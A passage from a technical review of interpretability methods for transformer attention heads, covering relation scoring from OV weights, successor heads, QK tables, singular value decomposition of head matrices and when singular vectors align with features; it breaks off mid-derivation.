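Elhelo and Geva also compared the trained heads in each layer with random matrices whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as that layer's OV matrices. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. This baseline is somewhat weak because the random matrices have full rank, while a real OV matrix in GPT-2 xl has rank at most 64. Random matrices with the same singular values as the real heads would be a stricter comparison.

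A head could also pass without computing the relation. The noun-to-pronoun list has about 250 pairs but very few different targets, so a head that promoted "they" for every input would get every pair with that answer right. Similarly, with k = 25, a head that promoted all the letters of the alphabet for every input would score close to 1 on the list that maps words to their first letters. The published scores for Llama-3.1 8B rule out this explanation for first letters, because such a head would do about as well on last letters. The best first-letter head in that model scores 0.89, but no head scores above 0.27 on last letters.

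### Comparing the scores with running models

MAPS covers 20 relations of four kinds. Some are translations, such as English to Spanish, and some are facts about the world, such as which city is a country's capital. The others are linguistic, such as turning an adjective into its comparative, or algorithmic, such as finding the first letter of a word. Elhelo and Geva dropped a relation for any model whose tokenizer left it with 30 or fewer single-token pairs, so some relations have no score in some models.

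Their first test compares the scores with what heads write when the model runs. They put each source word at the end of short prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output at the last position by the unembedding, and counted how often the right target was in the top k. They avoided giving the model the word alone, because heads tend to attend too much to the first token of a text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also mentions this problem when it warns about interpreting attention patterns. They then correlated the two sets of scores across heads, once with each head's attention forced onto the source word and once with attention left free.

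When a head can attend only to the source word, its output is W_OV times the residual vector there, apart from biases, and the score from the weights uses the same W_OV. This version of the test therefore mainly checks whether a vector computed from the token alone is a fair substitute for the residual vector the head receives. In Llama-3.1 8B it usually was, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. The correlation was 0.67 for word to last letter, 0.46 for product to company and 0.44 for occupation to workplace. The last two are less worrying because even the best head in the model gets only 18 per cent of the products and 10 per cent of the workplaces right, so there is little for the scores to agree on.

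When attention is left free, a head's output also depends on the QK matrix, which MAPS ignores. This lowered the word-to-last-letter correlation to 0.36, and some drops were larger in other models, such as from 0.88 to 0.45 for copying in Pythia 6.9B. For example, head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small can copy names, as its weights indicate, but whether it does so depends on the prompt. Its name-copying score from the weights is 0.88, yet it promotes the name only 23 per cent of the time on "This is a document about" followed by a name, compared with 92 per cent on a prompt that lists names and their copies ("John->John; Donna-> Donna;").

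Correlations across a whole model also depend heavily on a few heads. At most 15 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass the threshold for any one relation, and most of the others score near zero on both measures.

As a causal test, Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by their score on a relation, zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at the last position, and had the model complete prompts like "The capital of France is". They removed up to 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B), stopping earlier if accuracy reached zero.

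| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing top-ranked heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 12B | Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
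| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The capital result for Pythia 12B is striking, and the damage was specific, since removing the same 75 heads only changed accuracy on two control tasks from 0.89 to 0.90. But only 31 heads in that model pass the 15 per cent threshold for capitals, so more than half of the removed heads do not implement the relation by MAPS's own criterion. The experiment therefore supports the ranking more than the cut-off. Setting dozens of outputs to zero is also a crude intervention, because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

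The Llama results are weaker. Removing 154 heads from the 70-billion-parameter model did not affect its noun-to-pronoun mapping, so either the high-scoring heads are not the ones that matter, or the model has other ways to reach the answer.

Besides the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, MAPS picks out 21 more heads that copy names. Six of these were already known as backups, which take over when the name movers are removed. MAPS misses one backup name mover and one backup negative head. The other 15 heads it picks out also seem to copy names, since their scores from the weights and their scores on a prompt had a correlation of 0.94 when their attention was forced onto a name. A study that starts from a single task would miss heads like these if the task never makes them attend to a name.

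### Finding a head's operation without a list

Scoring heads on relations finds only the relations somebody thought to test. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* looked at the largest entries of M instead, which has two drawbacks. Tokens with long embeddings dominate the list, and many of the largest entries may come from one source token. Elhelo and Geva therefore choose the source tokens first, using the ratio

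σ_t = ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖,

where e_t is the embedding of token t. The ratio measures how much the head stretches a token's embedding, whatever its length. It is tied to the singular values of W_OV: if s_i is the i-th singular value and θ_i the angle between e_t and the corresponding input direction, then σ_t² = Σ_i s_i² cos²θ_i. A token scores highly when its embedding lines up with the directions that the matrix stretches most. The choice matters a lot in practice. In GPT-2 xl, the mappings selected this way had almost nothing in common with the largest entries of M (on average, the overlap was 1 per cent of the two sets combined).

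For each head, they took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe the pattern or answer that there was none. It described a pattern for 62 per cent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers.

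Some of the lists are easy to recognise. Head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "months" to "year". Head 13 in layer 22 maps "psori" to "skin" and "ACL" to "knee". A head in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship". Among 107 heads with patterns, 38 per cent of the operations were semantic, 36 per cent were algorithmic (such as capitalising a word), and 26 per cent were linguistic (such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition").

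The 62 per cent is probably too high. Five graduate students checked the descriptions for 272 of the heads and found that GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80 per cent of cases. In 87 per cent of its mistakes, it described a pattern that the students could not see. If the same rates hold for all the heads, people would see a pattern in roughly half of them. Language models that interpret weights sometimes rely on prior expectations instead of the weights. In Kundu's experiments, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked what language three character-level models had been trained on, though only one was trained on English.

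The students were comparing a description with a list of mappings, neither of which shows how the head behaves on text. The list also covers only the 30 tokens the head stretches most, out of about 50,000. A head that copies every name moderately well but reacts unusually strongly to a few dozen medical terms would be labelled a medical head.

### The first MLP and successor heads

So far, "the token France" has meant whatever a head receives at the position of "France". A head in layer 20 receives not just the token's embedding but also everything that 20 layers have added to it, including information from other words. Elhelo and Geva give this as one possible reason for the poor coverage of early layers too, where heads may work with features that don't correspond to output tokens. The method also can't express operations that can't be written as pairs of tokens, such as completing an idiom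 or attending to the previous position.

Scores computed from single-token lists remain useful when the source is a name or word of several tokens. Elhelo and Geva built new lists of such sources for 11 relations, kept the original scores, and repeated the correlation test on three models. The correlation fell by more than 0.05 in only 11 of 64 comparisons, and never by more than 0.13. The targets still had to be single tokens.

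Replacing each token's raw embedding with the first MLP's output for that token, as the copy-suppression study did, takes little compute and gets closer to the vectors heads actually receive. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports better results from the same substitution, which showed that one of three heads in layer 16 maps objects to their superclass. MAPS uses it for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where Elhelo and Geva got better results without it, so both options are worth trying.

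Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used this approach to identify heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", "first" to "second" or "A" to "B". They computed W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E), where MLP_0 is the first MLP, for every head in a range of models, and tested each head on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which the correct successor gets a higher logit than any other token in the same sequence. They call a head a successor head if it scores above one half.

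They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, though not in every model they tried. In Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 scored eight times higher than the next best head. As an extra check, they tested the heads on Roman numerals, which were not in the original lists. Many successor heads handled these well, including those in all the Pythia models tested, but the one in the original Llama-7B did not.

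The head does the incrementing, although the first MLP is part of the calculation. Gould and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a method for estimating what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Directly after the first MLP, the estimated prediction was the successor less than 1 per cent of the time. For "Sunday", it was "morning", a common next word, rather than "Monday".

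The first MLP does supply the numbers in a convenient form. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, on the MLP's outputs. They found ten directions, one for each last digit. The direction for 2 is present in the vectors for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the direction for 7, the successor head's highest-ranked ordinal became "eighth". Swaps to a larger digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months.

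Swaps to smaller digits mostly failed because, as the token table shows, the head gives higher logits to all the later ordinals than to the earlier ones for an input like "fourth". The digit directions don't account for this bias, and an overall successor score wouldn't reveal it because the head still passes the test.

On ordinary text the head also does other things. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from its training data and measured how much the loss rose at each token when they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. Succession accounted for 38 per cent of the head's benefit. The head also completed acronyms, for instance by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD", copied earlier tokens, and promoted numbers larger than the one it attended to. Tests on days and months would have missed the acronyms. The weights do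 predict the head's main use. On 64 prompts with numbered lists, it contributed more to the correct next number than any other head in the model.

### Adding the QK matrix

A token table can also describe where a head attends. McDougall and colleagues built one for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. Each row corresponds to a token the model is about to predict, represented by its unembedding vector, and each column to a token that appeared earlier, represented by the first MLP's output for it. In 95.72 per cent of rows, the largest entry is where the two tokens match, so the head attends most strongly to the token the model is about to repeat.

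Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a head that only matched identical tokens might give a similar table. McDougall and colleagues so also tried the first MLP's output on both sides, and the match was much weaker. When the head gave a token in real text more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among its ten most suppressed tokens 78 per cent of the time, close to the 85 per cent predicted from the OV weights.

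The QK table gives a less complete account. On the indirect object task, the head attends to the correct name because of what earlier name movers have written to the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues split that contribution into a part along the name's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part affected the attention score slightly more, but the name's row in the table leaves it out.

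Accurate QK and OV tables would still not be enough to predict a head's effect, because softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose that a head at "speaks" gives "Toronto" an attention score of 2 and "Montreal" a score of 4, and that full attention to Toronto would change the logit of "English" by +5, while full attention to Montreal would change it by −1. If a text mentions only Toronto, and no other token gets much attention, "English" gains about 5. If it mentions both, the attention weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and "English" loses about 0.3. If it mentions Toronto twice and Montreal once, "English" gains about 0.3. The OV table shows the +5 and the −1, but not that one mention of Montreal can reverse Toronto's effect, or that a second mention of Toronto can make the effect positive again.

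Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for skip-gram, absence and counting rules, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of tokens. For each feature in a head's output, they compute how much each input feature promotes it through W_V and how strongly each pair of input features attracts attention through W_QK. A pair that attracts attention and promotes the output gives a skip-gram rule, such as "if" followed later by "then". A distracting key that attracts more attention but lowers the output gives an absence rule, and competition between the promoting and distracting keys gives a counting rule. They apply this method to every head in GPT-2 small.

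About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the output features well, and absence rules appeared in more than a quarter of the features as early as the first layer. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts on which a feature was most active from texts on which it was completely inactive. Cases in between are harder and more common. Features can also have roles that a token table can't represent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change where the next layer attends without matching any recognisable token.

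The drawback is that someone must interpret the features. A researcher tried this on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using published labels and without running the model. The OV connections were generally easier to understand than the QK ones, but many of the labels were poor. In GPT-2 small, the rules also fit less well in later layers, and each feature needs more of them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the features may be part of the reason.

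## Singular vectors as the directions a head reads and writes

Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes a head with directions computed from the head's own matrices. It doesn't need the model's vocabulary, which token tables use, or features that someone has to train and label, which rules built from sparse autoencoders use. But the SVD directions come without labels, and the model may not use them one at a time.

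### Splitting a head into 64 pairs of directions

The simplest OV matrix reads along one unit vector v and writes σ times another unit vector u. SVD expresses any W_OV as a sum of such matrices:

W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T.

The singular values σ_k run from largest to smallest. The read directions v_k are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions u_k. Applied to a residual stream vector x, this gives

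W_OV x = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · x) u_k.

For each k, the head measures how far x extends along v_k, multiplies by σ_k, and writes that much of u_k. In GPT-2 small at most 64 of these terms are nonzero. (Many papers write vectors as rows, which swaps the "left" and "right" singular vectors, so "read" and "write" are safer names.)

In the QK matrix both directions read:

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

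Term k adds a lot to the attention score only if the vector at the querying position has a large component along u_k, the vector at the attended position has a large component along v_k, and the two components have the same sign.

The SVD doesn't determine the signs of the singular vectors, because negating both u_k and v_k gives the same matrix. The labels "positive" and "negative" are therefore arbitrary. A single pair can also have two opposite effects, since the head writes along u_k when x points along v_k and along −u_k when x points the opposite way.

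To translate a write direction into tokens, a researcher multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest logits. For a read direction, the researcher takes its dot product with every token's embedding.

### Reading the directions as tokens

In 2022, two researchers tried this on the OV matrices of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and many of the lists had an obvious theme. For head 10 in layer 22, the top direction gave only very common words. The second gave words about writing, the third and fourth ways of recording things, the fifth and sixth journals and newspapers, and the seventh social media. Head 3 in the same layer had no overall theme, but its individual directions did. One of them had fire words at one end and ice words at the other. Random Gaussian matrices gave no themes.

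They also deleted single directions by subtracting σ_k u_k v_k^T from the matrix. On a prompt that called for "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered the word's log-probability much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting an ice direction raised it. This is evidence that the directions affect the model's output, although one deletion rarely changed the final prediction, probably because other layers do similar work.

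The evidence for heads is mostly examples. The researchers estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in later layers are readable, but they did systematic counts only for the MLP matrices, one by hand and one with GPT-3 as the labeller. In the OV matrices, they thought the lists often got worse after about the thirtieth direction.

The same procedure never worked for them on QK matrices. They suggested that attention often depends on syntax or position instead of meaning. An induction head, for instance, matches a token with an earlier copy of itself whatever the token is, so its directions need not pick out a group of related words.

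Later work has used the OV lists mainly as supporting evidence. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, 2025) studied heads that favour a true answer over a false statement in the prompt, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian". They unembedded the singular vectors of such heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and concluded that the heads specialise by subject, more so in the larger model. One of the GPT-2 heads was the copy-suppression head, which McDougall and colleagues had found to suppress most of the vocabulary, so a few themed lists would badly understate what it can do.

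Listing the nearest tokens can also miss part of a direction's meaning, as Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Concepts*. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the vocabulary contains only "red" and "apple", the top of the list may include one and miss the other. They worked on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, so they could compare a head's directions with whole phrases. Their algorithm rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights. It starts with the closest phrase, then repeatedly adds one that explains part of what is left over. The top direction of one head was 0.31 "pink red", 0.16 "red telephone", 0.15 "red and white factors" and 0.15 "scarlet reds", plus a fifth phrase.

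The algorithm also favours phrases similar to those already chosen. This makes the explanations easier to read, but it could make a direction that mixes unrelated things look more coherent than it is. Gentile and colleagues therefore measured both how well the phrases reconstruct the direction and how readable they are.

### When singular values are nearly equal

All of this assumes that SVD gives one definite set of directions. It doesn't if two singular values are equal. Suppose σ_1 = σ_2 = σ, so that the first two terms add up to σ(u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T). Choose any angle θ and let

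u_1' = cos θ u_1 + sin θ u_2 and u_2' = −sin θ u_1 + cos θ u_2,

with v_1' and v_2' defined in the same way. When we multiply out u_1' v_1'^T + u_2' v_2'^T, the cross terms cancel and cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, which leaves u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T. The rotated vectors are still perpendicular and of length 1, so they are an equally valid decomposition of the same matrix.

Suppose a head maps "France" to "Paris" and "dog" to "puppy" with equal strength, and that the two input directions are perpendicular, as are the two output directions. At θ = 45 degrees, one pair of singular vectors reads the sum of "France" and "dog" and writes the sum of "Paris" and "puppy". The other pair reads and writes the corresponding differences. Someone who saw only the tokens listed for each pair might wrongly conclude that the head links dogs with capitals.

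When singular values are close but unequal, their singular vectors have definite directions, but small changes in the weights can rotate those vectors by a large angle. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has its singular vectors along the axes. Changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns them by about 32 degrees. If the 1.01 is replaced with 2, the same change turns them by only about 0.6 degrees.

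A reader raised this problem under the 2022 post. In the post's plot of one OV matrix's singular values, nearly all the values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. If so, the matrix would be close to a projection, and only the space spanned by its directions would mean anything, not the individual vectors. One of the two researchers agreed with the argument but said the plot was misleading. It used a logarithmic scale and included the values after the 64th, which are zero apart from rounding error, and the drop at that point made the earlier values look flat. In a new plot of only the first 64, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with a steeper drop at the start, and the researcher saw none very close to its neighbours.

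This answers the worst version of the objection, but the gaps between singular values are still small. If the largest value is about 10, an exponential fall to 0.6 over 64 values makes each about 4 per cent smaller than the one before. Changing the weights by a few per cent of those values could then mix neighbouring directions. The top few directions, where the values fall faster, should be more reliable than the fortieth. To test the rest, one can add a little noise to the matrix, decompose it again and check which lists stay much the same.

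The instability is worst for a pure copying head, whose 64 singular values are all equal. SVD could return any 64 perpendicular directions in the space the head copies, so any themes in the lists would come from an arbitrary choice of directions.

SVD also limits how many directions it can return. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so a head of rank 64 has at most 64 write directions, but a model can store many more than 64 features in 64 dimensions if they overlap slightly. For example, a head might copy three features equally, each represented by a unit vector in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Its matrix is M = f_1 f_1^T + f_2 f_2^T + f_3 f_3^T, which equals 1.5 times the identity. Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the singular vectors, and no such pair includes all three features. Another reader of the 2022 post raised this limitation,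 and the researchers agreed. They hoped that if a model packs similar features close together, a singular vector would at least be a useful average of them.

### Signals between heads

A direction can be useful without a readable token list if we know which later heads read it. Elhage and colleagues had proposed measuring how strongly an earlier head feeds a later one with a composition score. For an earlier OV matrix W_1 and a later head's OV matrix W_2, it is

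‖W_2 W_1‖ / (‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. When the later head reads the signal through its queries or keys, its QK matrix takes the place of W_2, transposed in the case of queries.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tests this score on GPT-2 small heads whose connections were already known from the indirect object task. The known pairs do not reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper then replaces W_1 with a single term σ_k u_k v_k^T of its SVD. The singular value cancels, and the score becomes ‖W_2 u_k‖ / ‖W_2‖, which measures how strongly the later head reads that one write direction. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the score would be about 1/√768, or 0.036.

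Scoring each singular direction separately made the connections between heads much clearer. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. One direction of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with the QK matrix of head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant direction too. A head that detects repeated tokens fed the inhibition heads through two of its directions. The search found nothing similar for the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads, which runs through keys.

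Merullo and colleagues tested the directions by deleting them. They measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-matching direction from one inhibition head generally reduced this score by 7 to 14 per cent, though it had little effect in head 3 of layer 7. Keeping only the best-matching direction in each inhibition head lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the direction with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04, so the direction each head writes most strongly contributed little to inhibition here.

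They then replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its best-matching write direction, which removed any information about the names in the prompt. Scaling the vector one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The direction therefore encodes position in a list of two, which no list of tokens could express.

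Interventions like this can mislead because changing activations along a direction may work through a path the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations along these directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35 per cent of cases. A direction that earlier researchers had optimised for the task by gradient descent did slightly better, at 111.5 and 45.1 per cent, so a much better direction is unlikely to exist.

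The same directions matter in longer lists. In one test, the prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and GPT-2 small has to supply the missing one. Setting the activations along the top three inhibition directions according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, which is the unmodified model's level with four. Because the intervention used the right answer's position, these gains show how much control the directions give, not that the model solves the task better.

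Merullo and colleagues also used the weights to look for undescribed connections, and found that head 3 in layer 8 feeds the same name mover strongly. On text, that head attends to plausible continuations. For example, it attends from "eating" back to "pork", but much less from "drinking". But adding its write direction to the residual stream changed the name mover's attention inconsistently across examples. They could use the weights to decide which heads to examine, but not to determine what the connection does. The method also cannot compute query and key scores directly for models with rotary position encoding.

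### Splitting a single attention score

The composition score does not depend on the input, so it cannot show which directions a head uses on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, computed the 64 terms σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j) of an attention score separately. They expected the score of a head that detects a few features to come from a few large terms.

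To decide which terms count, they treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and the rest as signal. If the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four sum to zero, so the signal is 9 and 6.

They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts from the indirect object task and looked at cases in which a head put more than half of its attention on one token, ignoring the first token of the prompt. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The number depended on what the head does. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, relied mostly on one term. Head 6 in layer 8, an inhibition head, used the same six or so on most prompts. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated tokens, used many, as expected for a head that has to compare all the dimensions of two tokens. The numbers were similarly small on unrelated text.

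Knowing the signal makes it possible to trace its origin. For every earlier head, they computed how much its output adds along the signal directions, and kept the smallest set of heads that account for at least 70 per cent of the total. This restriction to signal directions made the known inhibition heads stand out from the many earlier heads that otherwise seemed to contribute to the name movers. Tracing backwards from three name movers recovered the heads in Wang and colleagues' published circuit with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69, so roughly half of the traced heads were not in that circuit. Some of these may be false alarms, but others were very active, such as a head that attends to the verb and feeds an inhibition head.

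For almost all the connections tested, removing the signal made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better. These edits were tiny, and the residual vectors before and after them usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

A head attends strongly to a token with a large score only if the other tokens score lower. The 2025 version of the method therefore decomposes relative attention, the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Subtracting the average also cancels anything that W_QK adds equally to every key's score, which does not affect the softmax output. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method and reports less noisy circuits and signals that can often be described in a few words.

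These results explain why QK directions looked meaningless in 2022. Franco and Crovella measured how far the recorded residual vectors extend along the directions, instead of translating the directions into tokens. For the name mover in layer 9, the strength of the key-side signal cleanly separated names from all other words.

### Several directions inside one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular directions to look for separate computations within a head. They decomposed every head's QK and OV matrices in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, and gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the mask values to mask as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original's. For masked directions in the OV and MLP matrices, they substituted activations from an altered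 prompt with a different answer, instead of zeros.

They tested three tasks: indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she", and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one.

| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence from the full model | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
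| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. Ahmad and colleagues call the loss from masking minimal on the year and pronoun tasks. That is fair for pronouns, but on the year task the masked model gave an exact match only a third of the time. The learned masks did much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values, which is consistent with what Merullo and colleagues found for the inhibition heads.

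Ahmad and colleagues then examined the QK directions with high mask values in head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers. The top direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of the prompt than to later tokens. The seventh separates names, which average +3.52, from action words such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.44. The 28th responds to names, and more strongly to a first mention than to a repeat (5.22 and then 2.07 for "Kevin"). They conclude that the head performs several independent computations.

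The first-token direction looks separate, since heads commonly attend to the first token when they have no other function to perform. The other two are less convincingly separate, because both raise the scores of names and could be two parts of a single rule, "attend to names", that SVD happened to split. Showing that they are independent would require text on which the head uses one without the other. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish what each direction causes, and that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match meaningful operations.

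They intervened on OV directions that favour "he" or "she". Swapping in the average activation for the opposite gender reversed the model's pronoun, but near-complete reversal required multiplying the singular values by up to about 20. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but not that they determine it at their normal strength.

### When a singular vector matches a feature

All these methods assume that singular vectors line up with the features a model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when this should happen. They built a toy model whose features they could see directly. Each token is a sum of some of N feature vectors in D dimensions, with random strengths. The model learns the feature vectors by being trained to reconstruct the strengths from the token, and one attention head learns to attend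 when particular pairs of features occur in the query and key.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair that was supposed to cause attention, the QK matrix had a single large singular value. The two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the pair's two features, which had become perpendicular to all the others. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such pairs, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed how strongly each pair was supposed to cause attention. In smaller runs, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was at least 0.997 over five random seeds. The features and singular vectors stopped matching when features were too rare for the head to learn.

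The theorems consider a head with only one relevant pair, x_1 in the query and y_1 in the key, and hold the features fixed. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the possible query features, each of length 1, and let Σ_X = X X^T. Define Σ_Y in the same way for the keys. Training then has a unique best solution,

W_QK = α (Σ_X^-1 x_1)(Σ_Y^-1 y_1)^T,

where α is a positive constant. This has rank 1, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X^-1 x_1 and Σ_Y^-1 y_1, not along x_1 and y_1. The proof trains the head to imitate a target head that already has this form, and shows that no other matrix would do as well. The form itself is an assumption about what a good detector looks like.

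If the features are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Otherwise, the head's best detector for a feature differs from the feature. Suppose Σ_X has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so that the other features are concentrated along the first axis. For a feature pointing along (1, 1), the singular vector points along (0.25, 1), which is 31 degrees away. The singular vector gives less weight to the first axis because a signal there could come from many other features.

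Another theorem limits the error when the features are nearly isotropic. Write Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) and Σ_Y = (N/D)(I + E_Y), and let e_X and e_Y be the largest singular values of E_X and E_Y, both assumed to be below 1/2. Let τ = 4 e_X e_Y + 2 e_X + 2 e_Y. If τ < 1, the sine of the angle between each singular vector and its feature is less than τ/(1 − τ). If e_X and e_Y are both 0.05, the angle is below about 15 degrees. If both are 0.1, the limit is about 52 degrees, and if both are above about 0.11, the theorem no longer limits the angle.

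In a final theorem, the head is fixed and the features can change. With two feature pairs, a penalty on overlap between features pushes the second pair's key feature to become perpendicular to the first's. This helps explain why several features can match singular vectors at once, since singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other. For more than two pairs, the evidence comes from the simulations.

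In a language model nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence instead. If singular vectors match features, and a token pair contains only a few relevant ones, a few terms should account for most of the relative attention. They measured this with

S = (average of |c_k|)² / (average of c_k²),

where c_k is the k-th term. S is 1 if all 64 terms are the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero. In Pythia-160M, a small model with published training checkpoints, S fell during training for the heads known to take part in the indirect object task. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the relative attention. In most of the GPT-2 heads they examined, a small number of terms was also enough.

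Sparsity of this kind could reflect a few large singular values. To rule that out, they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the sparsity disappeared. Some of the largest terms also came from the smallest singular values. The control is good, but the Pythia test used a single prompt and 12 heads, with one token pair per head, and some heads did not become sparse.

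Sparse scores are also weaker evidence than a direct match between vectors. In real models, some directions are heavily overrepresented among residual stream vectors. A singular vector along one of these directions could produce a large term for many token pairs without representing any particular feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that many singular directions have turned out to be interpretable, which suggests that the problem doesn't affect all of them.

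They also tested heads with more relevant feature pairs than dimensions. With a head dimension of 5 and up to 10 pairs, the pairs that should cause the most attention still got a singular vector each, and the weakest pairs all shared the last one. Sharing a singular vector also causes errors in the head itself. For example, if one pair links "open bracket" to "close bracket", another links "verb" to "subject", and both share a direction, a verb in the query will also attract attention to closing brackets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) learns query and key components instead of computing them by SVD.

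## What the shape of a weight spectrum can and cannot show

Many studies drop the singular vectors and keep only the singular values. This reduces each head to a list of 64 numbers, which is easy to plot and compare across heads. Heads with very different functions can have identical lists, yet researchers often take a few large values to mean that a head follows a simple rule, and many similar values to mean that it does something more complex.

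### Different functions, same singular values

Suppose a head deals only with the seven days of the week, and each day is represented in the residual stream by a unit vector perpendicular to the others. The head's OV matrix is then a 7-by-7 table.

| What the head writes on reading "Monday" | Matrix | Singular values | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | identity | seven 1s | 1 |
| The negative of "Monday" | minus the identity | seven 1s | −1 |
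| "Tuesday" | cyclic permutation | seven 1s | 0 |
| "Sunday" | the same permutation, reversed | seven 1s | 0 |

None of these matrices changes the length of any vector, so all their singular values are 1. Yet one head copies, one suppresses, and one is an idealised version of the successor heads that Gould and colleagues found. The cyclic permutation has a copying score of 0 because its eigenvalues, the seven complex seventh roots of 1, are evenly spaced around a circle and add up to zero. The reversed permutation has the same eigenvalues, so even the eigenvalues and singular values together do not distinguish a head that writes the next day from one that writes the previous day.

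The same thing happens with any matrix. Let P and R be orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection), and let W' = P W R. Then

W'^T W' = R^T W^T P^T P W R = R^T (W^T W) R,

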